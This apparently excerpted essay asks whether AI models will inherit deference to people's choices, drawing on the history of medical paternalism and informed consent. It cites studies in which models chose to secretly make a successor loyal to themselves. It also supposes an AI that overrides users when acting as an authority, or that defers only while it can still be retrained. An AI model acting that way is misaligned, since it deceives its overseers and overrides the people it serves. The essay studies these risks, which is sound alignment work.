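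The conclusion follows from the two premises only if a norm's short history makes a model hold it less firmly, and if the way people write about patients is a fair guide to how they treat one another's wishes in general. Both assumptions are doubtful, although I think the second is more plausible than it first appears.

### Whether text shapes what a model does

The best direct evidence for the first premise concerns text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on the same web text, varying only the material about AI systems. They asked each model to choose between a safe action and a tempting unsafe one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents in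 which AIs behaved well, the rate fell to 9%. Documents in which AIs behaved badly raised it to 51%.

The documents about well-behaved AIs also helped on questions for which the researchers had written no documents, reducing unsafe choices from 40% to 6%. The documents about badly behaved AIs made no difference there. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the documents about well-behaved AIs still chose the unsafe action less often than the ordinary model, 9% of the time compared with 34%. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) also presents evidence that training on documents is especially effective for robust alignment, though computing costs prevented a clean comparison with the usual training on instructions.

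These small models answered questions with two options, so the results are a weak guide to what a powerful AI would do. They support the premise that text shapes dispositions, but they also suggest that medical text may be the wrong text to worry about. If 1% of the training data can have so large an effect, the amount of paternalist writing matters less than whether a model treats it as a description of how an AI should behave. Percival was advising doctors, so stories in which an AI respects or overrides a person's refusal may affect a model more than anything he wrote. Developers can easily produce such stories.

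Post-training then affects which values a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked four models 550 questions on eleven disputed topics over the course of post-training. The largest changes came early, while the models were learning to imitate example answers. Training a small Llama model on examples from real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it on artificial instructions raised that probability by only one point and support for immigration by 15. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions about immigration, so developers can evidently pass on values without intending to.

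In the next stage, models learn from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. This usually changed their values little, because both answers in a pair tended to express the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that clearly differed in values, the training could change the model's values. A developer who wants a model to accept a patient's refusal therefore probably needs pairs in which one answer accepts it and the other does not. General examples of politeness and helpfulness may not change how the model responds to a refusal. But the study measured the opinions models expressed, which may not match the advice they give.

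A system can also know about deference without being motivated by it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he replied to Yudkowsky and Soares in November 2025, accepts this. But he thinks that models are more likely to be motivated by human concepts because they learn them so early. Evolution could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes, since they had no concept of genes. A language model has concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, and presumably consent, before post-training begins. Carlsmith still finds it plausible that the motives of current systems are strange in ways their behaviour has not yet revealed.

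### Recent in history, common in text

The second premise is historically true, but a model does not learn norms in the order societies adopted them. Most training collections consist mainly of recent English text, and much of their material on the doctors of 1961 comes from writers who disapprove of them. A model may therefore learn a norm that is sixty years old and strongest in a few rich countries better than one that most of humanity followed for two thousand years. People can also hold new norms firmly. The American doctors who favoured disclosure in 1977 were less open to changing their minds than those who had favoured concealment in 1961.

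So there is little reason to expect inherited deference to be weak merely because it is new. There is better reason to worry that it will be unstable. A model can learn both paternalism and deference and follow whichever seems to fit the situation. It might defer to a user who asks for advice in her own name, but override the same user when it plays an experienced doctor or a worried son. A developer who tested the model only in ordinary conversation would see the deference but not the overriding. Post-training can make the deference more general, but the training examples have to include situations in which the model has authority over someone, and these may be rare.

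The conflict between respecting people's preferences and doing what is best for them also arises outside medicine. Medicine was unsurprisingly late to defer to patients, who know much less than their doctors and are often frightened or in pain. In other parts of life people have long left one another alone. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith describes niceness as responding directly to other people's preferences, so that a person's not wanting something is itself a reason not to do it to him. He contrasts this with caring only about how well the world goes. Someone who cares only about that will be bothered that Jim watches bad television when Mozart would give him more pleasure, whereas a liberal will think it is Jim's own business.

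A very capable AI would know more than its users about almost everything, and would often be right that they were choosing badly. Its position would be more like a doctor's than a neighbour's. Medicine is one of the few areas in which people have repeatedly had to decide whether a well-meaning expert should do what a less informed person wants. If deference came late in medicine, that is a reason to worry about AI, even if neighbours have always respected each other's boundaries. Carlsmith does not claim that many kinds of agent would converge on the liberal attitude.

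Carlsmith's later essay suggests a way to depend less on an AI caring about people in exactly the right way. He would rather have systems that follow instructions and refuse certain actions outright than systems that pursue their own idea of a good long-term future. The law of battery works somewhat like this, and it can protect a patient even from a surgeon who is badly mistaken about what is good for her. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI might look for a nearby action that its rules do not forbid, and therapeutic privilege gave doctors an obvious one.

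### Deference under pressure

The most troubling difference between doctors and AI is that patients could push back against doctors. They sued, campaigned, complained to regulators and sometimes switched doctors. In a later round of the debate about AI kindness, one participant argued that people now care for one another fairly well because generations of badly treated people objected and had enough power to make others listen. If such pressure is what kept doctors acting in their patients' interests, an AI that nobody could sue or switch off would not face it.

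Christiano had considered a related argument, that kindness comes from a long cultural process which AI systems will not go through. He answered that human kindness extends to beings who took no part in that process. People do care a little about cows, for example, though cows cannot challenge how they are treated. But the comparison with patients is not reassuring. Patients could push back, and they gained the right to refuse treatment, while cows have gained only some protection from cruelty and are still eaten. A little kindness seems able to survive without pressure, but deference may need pressure when it goes against the stronger party's interests.

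Pressure was only part of why medicine changed. American doctors began telling patients that they had cancer although they had no general legal duty to name the disease. Young doctors can also learn to respect a refusal without having been sued, and a model that learns from their writing might do so too. It would be learning only the result of the struggle, but that is all most doctors learn. But doctors remain under pressure throughout their careers. In China, where a patient's relatives can make more trouble for a doctor than the patient can, many young doctors would hide an illness at the family's request even though they had studied informed consent.

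For now, AI systems are under much stronger pressure to defer than doctors ever were, since a developer can retrain a model that overrides its users. That pressure could produce real deference, or a system that defers only while someone can retrain it. The two might behave the same way until retraining was no longer possible. Will MacAskill, in an interview with Rob Wiblin, proposes training AI systems to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work and building institutions through which people can make credible contracts with them. Such arrangements could give a system something to lose. They would help most while humans still had something the system wanted and could enforce the bargain, and least against the overwhelmingly powerful AI that Soares and Christiano were discussing.

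### Huemer's argument from convergence

This would matter less if intelligent agents tended to arrive at deference whatever text they started from. Michael Huemer's argument in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) could be used to defend that possibility, though his subject is moral truth and he does not discuss AI or medical consent. He argues that the whole world has been moving towards liberalism, by which he means recognising that people are moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual, and opposing gratuitous coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Slavery is now illegal everywhere. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were by the early twenty-first century.

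Huemer thinks this cannot be random drift, because the changes fit together, have run in one direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. If each change had a separate explanation, their agreement would be a coincidence. His explanation is that liberal values are objectively correct and people slowly discover them. Some people understand these values better than their neighbours, though usually only slightly, and persuade others. John Locke defended toleration for other believers but not for atheists, and later reformers went further. Worthington Hooker, who attacked doctors' lies but did not want patients to decide, fits the pattern well.

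Applied to medicine, his reasoning would be that people will probably come to see that overriding a competent patient is wrong, because it is wrong and moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time. Paternalism will then probably decline, because people tend to abandon practices they regard as seriously wrong. On this view, the norm against paternalism is recent for the same reason that much of science is recent, and a sufficiently intelligent AI might discover it even if its training text did not contain it.

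The usual objection is that the societies were not independent. In *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, one speaker points out that important people in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear ties, but nobody infers that ties are objectively correct, because everyone knows the fashion spread. Hopster (2019) develops the objection in more detail in *Explaining historical moral convergence*. Countries negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together after a war that had affected many of them. Movements for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's arguments. Societies also grew richer, healthier and better educated at the same time, which could push their values in the same direction without anyone discovering a moral truth.

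Hopster adds that interest groups demanding their due typically brought about moral change, whereas on Huemer's account we would expect small groups of unusually perceptive thinkers to have done so. Abolition, for instance, succeeded partly because wage labour had become a workable alternative to slavery. The change in medical norms fits Hopster's account better than it fits one of pure discovery, since Percival already knew the arguments for telling patients the truth, set them out at length and rejected them. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues more generally that moral views can converge through causes unrelated to reasoning, so a realist needs further evidence that they converged for the right reasons.

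Copying does not easily explain why so many patients in Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted to know their diagnosis. But people can want to know what is wrong with them without having made a moral discovery.

"Convergence" may also be the wrong word. *Testing Moral Progress*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, argues that rising wealth explains the change in values better than moral learning does, and that history shows change, which need not reduce disagreement. Around 1960, for example, doctors in America and Japan largely agreed that patients should not be told they had cancer. By 1984 they disagreed sharply, and since then they have moved closer together again. Anyone who treated agreement among doctors as evidence of moral truth would have had a stronger case for concealment in 1960 than for disclosure in 1984.

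Even if Huemer is right about humans, his argument applies to AI only with a further assumption, because one of its premises is that humans tend to abolish practices they consider seriously unjust. An AI could recognise that overriding people is wrong and be unmoved by it. If Hopster is right, the prospects are no better, because the trade, shared institutions and mutual dependence that pushed societies towards similar norms might not constrain a system that needed nothing from anyone. Convergence among humans does make it likely that future training text will contain plenty of deference. Whether a powerful AI stays deferential will depend on how developers use that text and what they can still correct afterwards.
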